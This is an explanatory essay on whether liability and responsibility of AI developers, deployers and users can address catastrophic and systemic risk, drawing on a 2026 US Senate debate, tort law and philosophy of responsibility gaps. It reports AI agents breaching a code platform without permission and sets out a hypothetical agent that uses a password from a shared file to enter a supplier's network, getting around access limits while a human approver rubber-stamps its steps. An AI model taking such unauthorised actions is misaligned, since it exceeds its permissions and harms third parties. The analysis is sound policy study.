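# Whether the responsibility of AI developers and users can address catastrophic and systemic risk

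## What it means to answer AI risk with responsibility

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, advise patients and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and some have already caused harm. A common response is that the people and companies that build and use AI should be responsible for what it does, because they will take care if they expect to answer for it. Most people accept this reasoning for cars, medicines and dogs. Whether it carries over to AI depends largely on how big the harm is and how many people contributed to it, since a rule that works well for an injury to one person may be of little use when harm spreads through a population.

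The appeal to responsibility takes three forms, all of which appeared in the American debate between September 29 and October 1, 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had been breaking into computers without permission. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that in July hundreds of agents that OpenAI had created breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Politicians, companies and commentators disagreed about who should be held responsible for such break-ins.

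### Three forms of the argument

Some put the blame on whoever misuses an AI tool. In arguing against a Senate bill on AI hacking, the conservative opinion site RedState said that liability belongs to "the people who commit the act". It compared the bill to charging a carmaker for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars.

The fullest case for this view is *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* by a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial stake in the industry. The firm wants courts to presume that users are liable for what an AI system produces at their prompting. An injured person could overturn the presumption by showing that the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it designed the product for wrongdoing. Part of the reasoning is moral. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* argues that a person who commits fraud with AI has still committed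 fraud. The other part is practical. a16z concedes that developers control the design and that users cannot rewrite a model, but it argues that a developer could bring misuse close to zero only by refusing whole categories of requests, which would make the tool much worse for honest users. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the same point in 2024 about electric motors, which are used in both blenders and guided bombs. In a passage quoted in From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, he argued that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. The comparison works less well for AI agents, which may take steps their users never chose.

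A different view puts the duty on each company. On September 29, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on the most advanced AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes its central sentence, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signers promised internal controls and outside audits. The best reason to rely on companies is that they can act early. Courts step in after the damage and users see only the finished product, but a developer can measure a model's abilities during training and hold it back. The speed of AI agents is another reason. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told senators that agents often do too much too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely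 on other AI systems to monitor them. Outsiders could hardly do this monitoring without the company's help.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal replied, according to Krishnan, that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that the signers acknowledged it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

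Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, would rather rely on payment for harm. "You are responsible for the damage you cause," he wrote in a newspaper article quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, made the economic case for this view during a 2024 dispute over a California bill. When a developer does not pay for the harm its product does, strangers bear the cost, which economists call an externality. The institute argued that if the developer had to pay, building a product that does more good than harm should still be profitable. That doesn't quite follow, because a developer collects only part of the good its product does but would pay for all of the harm. Still, the basic argument is hard to dismiss, because somebody bears the loss in any case, and the victim is usually the person who had least to do with causing it.

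Hawley has stated his rule in several ways, and who pays depends on which one applies. In the article, he says companies should answer for damage they cause. At a Senate hearing the next day, he spoke of companies that make a "faulty" product and of companies that make one in a "reckless" way. His bill mostly uses the reckless version. A company can cause damage with a product that has no fault, and it can sell a faulty product after taking every care.

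### From developer to user

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, using a model that another company trained. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot tells her she can. The two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

| Party | In the example | What it can change |
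|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | The AI company | Training, testing, what the model refuses to answer |
| Deployer: puts the model into a product or service | The pharmacy chain | The chatbot's purpose and instructions, warnings, checks by staff |
| User: gives the system instructions | The customer | What she asks, and whether she follows the answer |

European law divides the chain a little differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU AI Act, the developer is a "provider" and a company that builds someone's model into its own AI system is a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in private life. The pharmacy would be both a downstream provider and a deployer, and the customer would be neither. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs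 from a system's intended purpose but that a provider could have foreseen. The user is therefore not automatically the only one responsible for misuse.

### What "responsible" can mean

All three parties and the model are causally responsible for the bleeding, because it would not have happened without what each of them did. Causal responsibility does not imply blame, since a storm is causally responsible for a flood but is not to blame for it.

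People are morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Philosophers usually tie this to knowledge and control, so it matters what people at the two companies knew or should have known, and what they could have done. If a manager at the pharmacy saw the chatbot give wrong drug advice in testing and launched it anyway, that manager is to blame. If nobody could have known that the chatbot would give wrong advice, it is much less clear that anyone is to blame.

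Role responsibility comes with a position. The chain's chief pharmacist has a duty to make sure the drug advice is sound, whether or not anything goes wrong. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator that can withdraw the pharmacy's licence. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, or exposure to legal punishment for it.

People can have one of these without the others. A company may owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault. A manager may deserve blame while the firm that employed them has gone bankrupt and pays nothing. Much of the confusion in the public argument comes from switching between senses. Hawley's maxim moves from causal responsibility ("the damage you cause") to liability, a step that needs a reason, such as the economic one LawAI gave. The sentence in the White House accord is about role responsibility.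 It sets out what companies ought to do from now on, but not who may punish companies that don't.

Responsibility includes duties to take care in the future as well as blame and compensation for past harm. The prospect of blame or payment can also change what people do beforehand. For very large harms, nearly all the value of responsibility would have to come from preventing them, because blaming someone after a catastrophe repairs very little of the damage.

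### How a court would look at the chatbot

Most claims for accidental harm in American law rest on negligence, which requires showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, explains that everyone owes others a duty of care, and that a court decides what that duty required by asking what a reasonable person would have done. The customer would have to show, say, that a careful pharmacy would have tested the chatbot on common pairs of drugs. If the pharmacy did so and still missed the error, she loses and gets no compensation. Nobody has yet settled how much care is enough for a chatbot. In a poll reported in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 75% of American voters wanted chatbots that give medical advice to meet the legal standard for licensed professionals. Under that standard,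 a court would compare the chatbot with a good pharmacist, which is far stricter than comparing it with other software.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, even if they were careful. In Hyperdimensional's example, a neighbour's dog slips through the fence and damages a car, and the neighbour has to pay however good the fence was. Under this rule, the customer would need to prove only her injury and its cause. Roll Call reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

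Product liability falls between the two. According to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, it lets an injured person claim when a defect makes a product unreasonably dangerous. If the defect is in the design, courts in some American states also ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. In this case, a safer design might automatically check a database of drug interactions before the chatbot answers. If that check would have been cheap and would have caught the error, the customer has a good case.

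She would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed a statute in 2025 to settle that point. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, supports the proposal with the comparison that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car. The court would then have to decide what counts as a defect in a chatbot. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that courts and scholars disagree over whether to judge by average performance, inherent risk or how much control the user had. A chatbot that is right 999 times in 1,000 may do better on average than a tired pharmacist, even if one of its errors put this customer in hospital.

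Whichever rule applies, she has to prove that the chatbot's answer was both a factual and a proximate cause of her injury. For factual cause, courts usually apply a "but for" test, which asks whether she would have been hurt without the chatbot's answer. If her doctor had given her the same bad advice that morning and she was going to take the pill anyway, the chatbot's answer is not a factual cause. Proximate cause limits how far liability extends along a chain of events. Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a later act by another person broke the chain. A pharmacy can easily foresee that a customer will follow its advice.

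Suppose, though, that a man tricks the same chatbot into helping him poison a relative. A court might treat his crime as an intervening cause that frees the pharmacy and the developer from liability, which is the legal version of the getaway-car argument. LawAI warns that existing law may work this way for attacks with AI, leaving victims with no one to sue except a hostile actor with little money. Foreseeability is also a problem when nobody meant any harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *AB 316* (2025) that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers and deployers did not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply the usual concepts to them.

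### Catastrophic and systemic risk

This is an ordinary case for a court. The injury is limited, the parties are few, and a pharmacy chain can pay a hospital bill. Catastrophic and systemic risks each differ from the chatbot case, but in different ways.

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that no responsible party could compensate for it. The damages may exceed everything the party owns, or money may be unable to repair the harm, as when the people owed compensation are dead. A systemic risk is the chance of large-scale harm that spreads through society or arises from the interaction of many actors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term from its origins in finance through the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008, and cites a standard definition that distinguishes the breakdown of a whole system from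 the breakdown of its parts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes systemic risks that arise even when every AI system works exactly as its designers intended.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and their capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that companies build on it.

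Hacker and colleagues find this too narrow, with good reason. A risk could stop being systemic in law merely because newer models had overtaken the one that posed it, even if the older model was still in use and just as dangerous. In another respect, the European usage is broad. The code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. One person using one model might be enough to cause some of these. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, and reserves "systemic" for effects on jobs and human autonomy.

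For the purposes of responsibility, a risk can be catastrophic or systemic without being both. If someone makes a pathogen with a single model's help and it kills millions, the harm is catastrophic, yet investigators might trace it from the killer through the deployer to the developer. They would then know whom to hold responsible, but nobody could pay for the harm. If thousands of employers screen applicants with the same model, and it marks down people with career gaps, the harm is systemic but not catastrophic. Each rejected applicant loses something modest, which each employer could afford to compensate. But few applicants will ever learn why they failed, and no single employer caused the pattern. Some risks are both catastrophic and systemic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden, decisive disaster with an accumulative one, in which many smaller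 AI harms compound and cascade until they threaten humanity. In the accumulative case, nobody could pay for the damage, and too many people would have contributed to it for anyone to work out each one's share.

### Two tests

An appeal to responsibility counts as protection against a particular harm only if it gives someone a reason to prevent the harm and there is someone able to answer for it, whom others can identify, reach, and make explain or pay. In MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, Hawley predicts that under his bill companies will have "every incentive to keep their products safe", which concerns only prevention. The pharmacy case meets both conditions, because the chain would like to avoid a lawsuit and can afford to lose one. For larger harms, one condition can hold without the other. A developer that faces a claim for ten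 times what it owns still has some reason to be careful, though it could never settle the claim. A government could pay a great deal towards the cost of an accident that it had no means of preventing.

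## Whether anyone can be blamed for what an AI system does

In the pharmacy case, a manager who launched the chatbot despite bad test results would clearly be at fault. But some philosophers think that AI systems will increasingly cause harm for which no human can properly be blamed. They call this a responsibility gap.

In a hypothetical case, a parcel company uses an AI agent to maintain its computers. One night a server fails, and the agent has instructions to restore service quickly. It finds a password in a shared file, uses it to enter a supplier's network and restarts a machine there. The supplier also serves a hospital, which loses access to its blood tests for six hours, and a patient dies. Before releasing the agent, its developer had warned in a published report that it sometimes got around access restrictions in tests. The manager who bought the agent had read the report. A technician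 on the night shift, who was supposed to approve the agent's risky steps, received 400 requests in eight hours and approved them all.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual view that people can be blamed only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has this control. The maker tells buyers what the machine will do, and the operator relies on that. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode.

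The next premise is that makers and operators both lose control of systems that learn. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker used a sound learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and nobody could have predicted this wait. The maker may even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make mistakes, so a mistake is not a sign of bad workmanship.

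Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise such systems, because the systems work too fast or have information that their operators lack, and that society will not give the systems up. Some harms will therefore occur for which nobody can fairly be blamed. This has always happened occasionally. When an operator on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, for example, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that learning systems will make such cases common.

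On this argument, nobody is to blame for the patient's death, because neither the developer, the manager nor the technician could predict that the agent would use that password that night.

Whether anyone can be blamed depends largely on what exactly they have to foresee. Matthias accepts in a footnote that makers can predict a system's behaviour statistically, for example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but dismisses this because it does not guarantee against errors. Blame rarely requires that kind of certainty. A drunk driver does not know whether he will hit anyone, but he is still to blame if he does. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) raise a different objection in *Find the Gap*, citing evidence from the cognitive sciences that people have similar trouble knowing and controlling what they themselves do. If blame required as much knowledge and control as Matthias's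 argument assumes, much everyday blame would be unfair too.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a related argument about autonomous weapons. In its example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

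The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they told the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks that whoever sends it into battle becomes responsible. A machine that learns and decides for itself will also do things its programmers neither foresaw nor wanted, and blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

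An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon can be compared to someone who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison and holds the officer responsible if the weapon is merely unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer did not control those choices. The machine itself could be blamed only if it could be punished. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will be able to suffer in this way. Autonomous weapons would then be like child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

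Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Matthias assumes that society will use learning machines and asks how morality and law should adapt.

The artillery example is a problem for Matthias because, if an officer is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, unpredictability alone does not remove blame. Sparrow needs the stronger claim that the machine's choices are its own, and does not say that any existing weapon meets that standard. The comparison with parents is also too lenient on developers, who can test many copies of a system before releasing it, which parents cannot do with a child.

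Other philosophers would blame the AI system itself. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends that view, and Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, outlines ways to hold AI systems responsible. Blaming the system may make sense of a victim's anger, but it would give the parcel company and the developer no reason to be more careful, and might give them an excuse.

### Whether a gap would matter

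In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard also denies that there is any gap to fill. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out the reasoning as a dilemma. If the harm traces back to a human, that human is responsible. If it does not, and machines are not fit to bear blame, nobody is a suitable target and it is a mistake to demand one, as it would be after an earthquake. Tigard is right that a harm with no one to blame can occur without any injustice in how people assign blame. But the dilemma does not settle whether a particular harm traces back to a human, which is the whole dispute in the parcel company case.

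Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps, where nobody can be blamed for a harm, may occur, but he sees little reason to worry about them. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Königs thinks they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. On this view, an engineer who neglected to foresee and limit the danger from a vehicle is to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is. Champagne replies that blame is useful because it discourages harm, so its absence must be bad. Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does.

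The point about discouraging harm is good, but the point about autonomy relies on a very demanding definition. Champagne uses "autonomy" to mean something like free will, and does not count a robot as truly autonomous if its maker had some input into the particular deed. On that definition, a developer whose training made an agent more likely to break rules has not built a truly autonomous agent, so cannot use its autonomy as an excuse.

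Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, answer that this assumes what is in dispute, since it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. Engineers also learned how strong a bridge must be partly from bridges that collapsed, which is a poor way to find the right standard for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

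The law has long dealt with harm without answering these questions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object or an animal does harm, courts either trace responsibility to a person or treat the event as an act of God. Strict liability, such as a neighbour's liability for their dog, compensates the victim without settling whether anyone did wrong.

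### The decision to release

People decided to release the agent before it did anything. Deborah Johnson, whose work on computer ethics Tigard cites, holds that the responsibility gap "depends on human choices". If releasing an unpredictable system was careless, the people who released it are to blame for doing so, even if they could not have foreseen the particular harm that followed.

Matthias comes close to conceding this in another footnote, where he allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. Sparrow similarly holds that a manufacturer who discloses a weapon's limitations is no longer responsible when those limitations cause harm. Both treat a warning as protection for the developer.

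A warning is also evidence against the developer, which cannot claim that nobody could have known after writing that its agent sometimes got around access restrictions. The premise about foresight therefore fails. The developer knew what kind of thing might happen, even though it did not know which network the agent would enter. The premise about control fails in part, because people at the developer controlled whether to release the agent, to whom and with what restrictions, though none of them controlled what it did that night.

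The warning also passes some blame to anyone who read it and could have acted on it. The manager read it and could have bought a different product or given the agent fewer permissions, so she takes on some of the responsibility. The hospital patient never saw the report and agreed to nothing. Warning a buyer does not give anyone permission to endanger strangers, who would be nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

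Even so, releasing an unpredictable system is not always blameworthy. Matthias describes a program for detecting lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. They knew it would tell some healthy people they had cancer, but releasing it may still have been right, because the alternative was often no expert diagnosis.

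The same weighing of harm against benefit applies to much larger risks, where even a small chance matters a great deal. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people means 100 deaths on average, which is a lot to risk for faster computer maintenance. At 1 in 10 million, the average is a tenth of a death. There may be no good way to tell which figure is closer for a disaster that has never happened, and developers can disagree in good faith. Blame is then clearest where a company ignored its own estimate or avoided making one.

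### Many hands

Blaming "the developer" also does not identify which people there were at fault. One team trained the model, another tested it, a third wrote the warning, and executives chose the launch date. At the parcel company, a contractor set the agent's permissions and somebody left a password in a shared file.

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which Dennis Thompson (1980) calls the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations can produce this problem without unpredictable machines, though AI adds more contributors and makes it harder to see what each one did.

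Thompson rejects two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. The developer's chief executive may have known nothing about the parcel company's permissions, and blaming everyone treats a tester who objected to the launch the same as the executive who overruled her. Thompson would rather judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted willingly. Someone then has to check people's excuses, such as that they made no difference or did not know. This is slow, but it may find several people partly at fault where a search for a single culprit finds none.

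Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Large teams write software, often using code from elsewhere, and people tend to regard bugs as inevitable, so everyone has an excuse. Tigard notes that she wanted an explicit standard of care and strict liability for producers. A standard of care sets out in advance what a competent developer must do, which makes it harder to claim ignorance later. Strict liability lets victims recover their losses without identifying who was at fault.

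Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that with so many contributors there is too much responsibility, not too little. Kiener means answerability, a duty to account for oneself to the people one has harmed. It falls on anyone who helped to cause a harm that they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contribute to a crash by a self-driving vehicle must likewise each answer for it, however small their part.

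In the parcel company case, the patient's family could ask the testers, the contractor, the manager and the technician to explain themselves. Their answers might well reveal negligence. But Kiener accepts that someone who was not at fault may need to say only that they did their best and that the failure was beyond their control. The prospect of having to say this is unlikely to make anyone much more careful.

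### The nearest human

It may be hard to find out who was in control of an AI system, or someone may have been given the job of controlling it without the means to do so. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes treating the first problem, a gap in knowledge, separately from the second, a mismatch of control, because the term "responsibility gap" has covered both.

The technician could not do her job properly, because she had only 72 seconds for each request even if she did nothing else all night. But there was an approval step, and the records show that she approved the fatal request, so an internal inquiry could easily attribute the death to human error.

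After an accident in an automated system, the human closest to it may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, because they protect the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The gap in responsibility may then not be visible, because somebody has been blamed. Sparrow raises a similar problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but may have no time to check whether the computer is right.

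Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, instead suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. They call this a "blank check". If the parcel company's chief executive had signed one, the company could not have left the technician to take the blame. The executive would also have had a reason to ask beforehand whether one person could properly check 400 requests. But the arrangement helps with prevention only if the person who signs can change how the system works. Otherwise, someone more senior just takes the blame for something they could not control.

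### Blame afterwards and duties beforehand

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, and that people who discuss only one miss much of the problem.

| Gap | What is missing | In the parcel company case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is fairly to blame | Everyone involved may have a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The technician cannot say why the agent needed the step she approved |
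| Public accountability | Public bodies that can justify their decisions to citizens | If a city council had used the agent, it might be unable to explain what a private developer's system did |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Nobody saw it as their job to limit which networks the agent could enter |

Active responsibility resembles the chief pharmacist's role responsibility, and it is the only one of the four that concerns the future. People may lack it because they do not realise they have a duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that any damage to people's privacy or well-being is not her concern. People may also lack it when they know their duty but have not been trained to carry it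 out or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

Blame and duty are connected, since people who expect a good excuse have less reason to take care. But a company can assign either one without the other. The parcel company could dismiss the technician and leave the agent's permissions as they were. The developer could have made one engineer responsible for blocking the agent from any network its customer did not own, with authority to delay the launch until the block worked. That might have saved the patient, even if nobody could agree on whom to blame when such a block fails.

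After a limited harm, blame can still do some good, because other companies see what happened and take more care. A catastrophe may leave no second chance, so it matters more whether someone had a duty to prevent it, knew about the duty and could act on it. Champagne, who thinks the gap is real, likewise concludes that any pressure on the makers of autonomous machines has to come before they release them. A developer that can foresee a kind of disaster has a duty to the people who might suffer it, even if it can't foresee the particular event. It is less certain that the developer will carry out that duty, because fear of blame is one of the usual reasons for doing so, and that fear is weaker if a large enough disaster would leave nobody able to blame anyone.

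## Harms that can arise when every party acts responsibly

The parcel company case involved plenty of carelessness, from the shared password to the overloaded technician. It is harder to see what responsibility can do when each company takes reasonable care and the harm comes from how their decisions combine.

People who study AI risk often sort it into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object that both categories lead people to focus only on the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. People then think of punishing the person or repairing the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want to add a structural perspective by also examining how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives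 affect the way people build and use it.

Their example is the railways of 1914. On one account, which historians dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous. If it helped one country find another's missiles and submarines, the second country might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

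One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask what would change if a single person behaved better. That might well prevent harm from misuse or an accident, but it would leave a structural risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Many cases involve both competitive pressure and decisions that deserve blame. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Other engineers might have done the same under that pressure, but the decision still deserves blame. In a comment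 on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observes that the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, a suggestion that companies may find convenient.

Safety rules for AI companies mostly deal with what each company's own systems might do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, leaves structural risks out of its list of what auditors should check. The list largely follows laws such as the EU AI Act and the companies' own safety policies. A company could pass such an audit while speeding up a dangerous race.

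### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model. Each can spend six months on safety tests or cut them to one month. The models will bring in $10 billion of profit in total, which the companies will share equally if they release at the same time. If only one cuts its tests, it releases first and takes $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other.

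Cutting tests also makes a serious accident more likely. An accident at either company would hurt both, because customers would leave and governments would restrict the technology. Each company that cuts its tests therefore costs both companies $1 billion on average. The table shows Alder's profit, then Birch's, in billions of dollars.

| | Birch tests fully | Birch cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
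| Alder tests fully | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Alder cuts its tests | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Birch tests fully, Alder earns 7 by cutting its tests and 5 by testing fully. If Birch cuts its tests, Alder earns 3 by cutting and 1 by testing fully. Whatever Birch does, Alder earns more by cutting its tests, and the same is true for Birch. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, both cut their tests and earn 3, although each would earn 5 if both tested fully.

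Each company considers what an accident would cost it but ignores what the accident would cost its rival and the public. The table leaves out the public's losses. A promise to test fully would not be enough, because each company would gain by breaking it and outsiders can't easily see how thorough the tests are. But if each company expected to pay more than $2 billion extra for cutting its tests, it would do better to test fully whatever its rival did. A fine could have this effect, and so could liability that companies expected to pay. Some scholars have proposed pooling developers' liability for this reason.

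Real companies have more reasons than Alder and Birch not to cut their tests. They compete over many releases, so a company that cuts its tests this year can expect its rival to cut its own next year, and some customers will pay more for a safer product. Both make restraint easier, but less so when there are many companies or when the first to succeed might win the whole market.

People with better motives than Alder and Birch can end up in the same position. Alder and Birch each knowingly take a risk for money, so it may seem wrong to call them responsible. Suppose instead that each chief executive sincerely believes that their own company is the more careful one and that the world will be safer if it stays ahead. Each then has a moral reason to shorten the tests a little. At least one of them must be wrong about being more careful, and neither can easily find out which.

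Governments can reason in the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their machines' speed. If the adversaries have the same policy, either side could start merely because it suspects that the other has.

### Small risks added together

Responsible decisions can add up to a large danger even without a race. Suppose that five companies each run a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that each has decided in good faith that the benefits of its work justify the risk. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% in a single year (1 − 0.99^5) and about 39.5% over ten years (1 − 0.99^50).

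None of the companies chose a risk of 39.5%. Each can truthfully say that its own work adds 1% a year, which alone would come to 9.6% over the decade. To keep the combined risk over ten years down to 1%, each company would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.02%, a fiftieth of what it had thought acceptable. A company can't work out that figure without knowing what the other four are doing.

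The figures depend on the companies' risks being independent, which may not be the case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems may fail together if their developers rely on the same tools and methods. In the extreme case, either all five companies cause a catastrophe in a given year or none does, and the combined risk is only 1% a year. But companies can also make one another more dangerous, as Alder and Birch do, which would raise each company's risk above the initial 1%.

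### A chain through several companies

Courts could hold a company liable for its own accident, but would find it much harder to hold it liable for making someone else's accident more likely. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who thinks liability should be the main tool for governing AI, concedes this limit in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil imagines that Meta releases a model, Llama 4, for anyone to download. Chinese AI companies learn from it and move closer to the most advanced models. Under this pressure, OpenAI works faster and less carefully, then releases a system that causes harm.

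Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists had used a modified Llama 4 to build a biological weapon, but that it could not be liable for the harm from OpenAI's system.

A victim who sued Meta would first have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the release, which would be difficult because OpenAI had other rivals and might have hurried anyway. Even with that proof, the claim would probably fail on proximate cause. Every step after the release is a free decision by another organisation, and courts may treat OpenAI's decision to take less care as breaking the chain of causation. Meta could have foreseen that its rivals would speed up, but it could hardly have foreseen which of them would make a serious mistake or what it would be. A court that accepted this claim would also struggle to reject claims against the chip makers, investors and researchers who had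 sped up the race.

The victim could still sue OpenAI and might be compensated. But a payment by OpenAI gives Meta no reason to consider how its next release will affect the race. Publishing training methods can create the same problem as releasing a whole model. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes a leading company that publishes details of its methods, which helps slower companies catch up and so pushes the leaders to be less cautious. Weil doubts that this company could be held liable either, and suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

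### Harm that builds up slowly

Weil's chain ends in a particular accident, but some harms might build up for years without one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* compares what it calls accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. It describes a world in 2040 where manipulation, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have weakened institutions so much that a further shock could bring them down. But criminals and reckless governments do much of the damage in this scenario, so more responsible behaviour would prevent a good part of it.

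Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that would need no wrongdoing. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of America's national income is paid to workers, which gives them money to spend, and businesses produce what they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to keep citizens reasonably content.

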